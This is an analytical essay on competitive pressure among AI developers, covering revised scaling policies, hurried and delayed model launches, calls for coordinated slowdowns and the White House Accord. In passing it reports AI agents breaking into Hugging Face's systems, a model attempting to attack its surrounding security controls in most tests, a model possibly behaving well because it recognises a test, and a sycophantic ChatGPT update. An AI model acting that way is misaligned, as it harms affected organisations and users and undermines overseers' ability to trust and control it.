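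In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Polborn draws a similar conclusion about reckless players from a model. Anthropic added that the situation its policy describes had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule in anticipation of a careless rival.

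People disagreed about how much had changed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic's employees had described it that way. The written exceptions support Karnofsky in part, but a commitment with exceptions that Anthropic had to invoke and defend was still a stronger restraint than no commitment.

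Anthropic now makes three narrower promises about competitors:

- If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer believes the lead is significant.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
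- If one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic promises restraint when it is far ahead or when everyone else is careful, but not when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries theorists of AI races most.

The promises to delay also take effect late, because they apply only once a model is "highly capable." This means that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that it has contributed to doubling the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down don't count, however much they contribute.

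These documents are good evidence that companies take rivals into account, since Anthropic names competition as its reason. They are weaker evidence of what a company will do under pressure, because a firm with a permissive rule may still choose to wait. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best (Anthropic, 2026).

### Launches that came early

Google's response to ChatGPT is probably the clearest case of a rival changing how much risk a company will accept. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot, The New York Times reported on an internal Google presentation that laid out plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI products and to create a faster review process for them. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the next month. The risks in question were mostly false or offensive answers.

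Anthropic, a more cautious company, followed a similar path with its first model. It trained a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the industry. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, saying that its lead over the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. Parents who sued the company over their son's suicide allege that it moved the launch up to beat Google. No court has ruled on that claim.

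In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed the shorter time on pressure to stay ahead of competitors. Within days of the report, OpenAI published the framework with the competitor clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out the timing.

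The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how good the tests were. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and a company that has already tested similar models should need less time to test a new one. But some problems take a long time to find. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that people discovered certain dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

Companies also rush for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Later in April 2025, OpenAI gave too much weight to its customers' approval when it released an update to ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because users in a trial liked the new version.

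### Models that came late

Developers have also held models back while their competitors continued. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. It gave selected companies and organisations access so that they could repair their systems first, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

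Anthropic's stated reason was safety, which is believable because the model's abilities would have been immediately useful to criminals. But the decision had other advantages. The model was expensive to run, so a general release would have used a lot of scarce computing power. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's technology to some of the largest companies in the world, several of which became early users. Credits cost a developer less than their face value. These facts don't show that the safety reason was false, but they make Mythos Preview a weak test of how much profit the company would give up for safety.

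OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is better documented. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks to secure its research computers. It also postponed its largest planned training run. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its forthcoming model Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

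OpenAI's own framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused many Astra jobs but let others continue under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted the large training run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and stated that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

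That could be a sign of haste or of good preparation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well because it is being tested.

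OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so a fixed budget covers about 17% less work. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them.

A rough calculation suggests that a large developer could afford a short delay. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a company with that revenue lost a tenth of its sales during a two-week delay, it would lose about $256 million. The damage could be greater if rivals gained a lasting lead. In Gan's model, falling two weeks behind costs a lab slightly more than 1% of what it expects to gain, which could be billions of dollars for a company worth more than a trillion.

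These cases count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer can slow down while others continue. Anthropic gave up some sales and later delayed a training run, and OpenAI gave up some time.

But the delays lasted weeks or months, and the danger was unusually easy to see. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, which could bring lawsuits and frighten customers, so self-interest alone might have led it to stop. A developer that only suspected hidden misalignment would find it harder to justify the same delay to its staff and investors.

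One company's restraint may also achieve only a short delay. Less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI broadly released Astra, which it said could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. The delay usefully gave software makers time to make repairs, but Anthropic's decision could not keep such abilities off the market for longer than its rivals needed to develop them.

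### Leaders who would stop if others did

Company leaders have increasingly said they want to slow down together. When Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed a joint pause in January 2026, Amodei's main doubt was about China. He said if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could reach an agreement.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, employees of AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is a more modest request than an immediate halt. The request also addresses Amodei's doubt, because nobody can enforce a limit on speed without a way to check who is obeying it.

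Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

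Three such waits would add six to nine months to the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model, while the common rule adds 51 months. Amodei's plan is mild by comparison, although the power to block training could add much longer delays.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies bending regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because a market leader might like a law that makes it harder for new competitors to enter.

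The details only partly fit the charge. A compulsory wait holds back whoever has the strongest model and gives others time to catch up, so it would hurt a leader like Anthropic more than a start-up. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Outside testing and resident evaluators fit the charge better, since a rich company can pay for them much more easily. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only above a high level of computing power or capability.

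Leaders' statements are still weak evidence of what they would do. A chief executive gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else stops, as long as nobody expects that to happen. The promise also makes the executive sound responsible while the company continues as before. It would be stronger evidence if it came with a signed agreement, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.

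### The White House Accord

The companies did sign something on September 29, 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia to four layers of oversight, which Gan describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
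- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though the text leaves open turning the steps into law. In December the White House said the companies would have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

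Gan objects that the accord doesn't limit speed, so labs would still hurry and offset part of any gain in safety. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If labs kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by using 61% of their computing power to make AI more capable, up from 50%, and the risk would fall only to 66%, erasing about a quarter of the benefit.

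According to Gan, even turning the accord into law wouldn't solve this if the law still let each company choose its own speed. That objection is sound within the model, but safety and speed are harder to separate in practice. OpenAI delayed its largest training run because it didn't yet meet new security requirements. If an auditor could delay training in the same way, a safety standard would also limit speed. The accord would then most slow the least prepared companies, where a delay would probably help most. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it gives auditors no obvious power to stop anyone.

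Competitors that agree to a binding limit on the speed of their research may attract the attention of antitrust authorities, whose job is to stop companies from cooperating at their customers' expense. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that such an exemption would be harmless.

### Telling rivalry from other motives

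A company may release a model early because it fears a rival, wants to please its investors, or believes the model is safe. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Goldman Sachs expected spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and that spending has to earn a return.

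Investors' demands and rivalry are partly the same pressure, because a company's shares are worth more if it leads. But a company with no close rival would still have to repay its investors, and a developer with patient owners might still race to avoid falling behind.

The best evidence would come from plans that companies record in advance, including how large they think the risk is and how long they intend to test. Suppose the firm in the base case puts the risk at 4% and plans to test for two months. Releasing immediately is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6, and waiting is worth 6, so it waits. A rival then launches a similar model, and the value of waiting falls to 5. If the firm releases its model the next week and still estimates the risk at 4%, a belief that the model is safe can't explain the change of plan.

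If the estimate suddenly drops to 1% without any new test results, the rival's launch may have made the firm want to believe that its model was safe. In that case, researchers who looked only at the final estimate would attribute it to honest misjudgment rather than competition.

To separate the effect of investors from that of rivals, researchers could compare releases made just before a share sale or funding round with releases made just after a competitor's launch. If testing times typically vary by 20 days for other reasons, and a rival's launch shortens them by 10, a reliable comparison takes about 64 releases near a rival's launch and 64 others. A few large developers would need years to produce that many, and their testing methods would change in the meantime. Researchers could settle individual cases much sooner with internal messages about why a release date moved, and lawsuits sometimes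 make such messages public.

Pauses can help show whether developers do more safety work when competition eases. When OpenAI postponed its largest training run in August 2026, its rivals briefly faced less pressure. If they had kept records of their planned training and testing, researchers could see whether they used the time for safety work or tried to get ahead. The same records would help test Gan's prediction that rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does.

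Governments could also take the leaders at their word and offer them a joint pause with inspections and penalties. A company that was racing only because of its rivals should accept. A company that thinks its systems are safe has little reason to accept, and one under pressure from investors would first have to persuade those investors. A company in the lead might sign just to keep its position, so a signature from a company that was behind would be the most informative.
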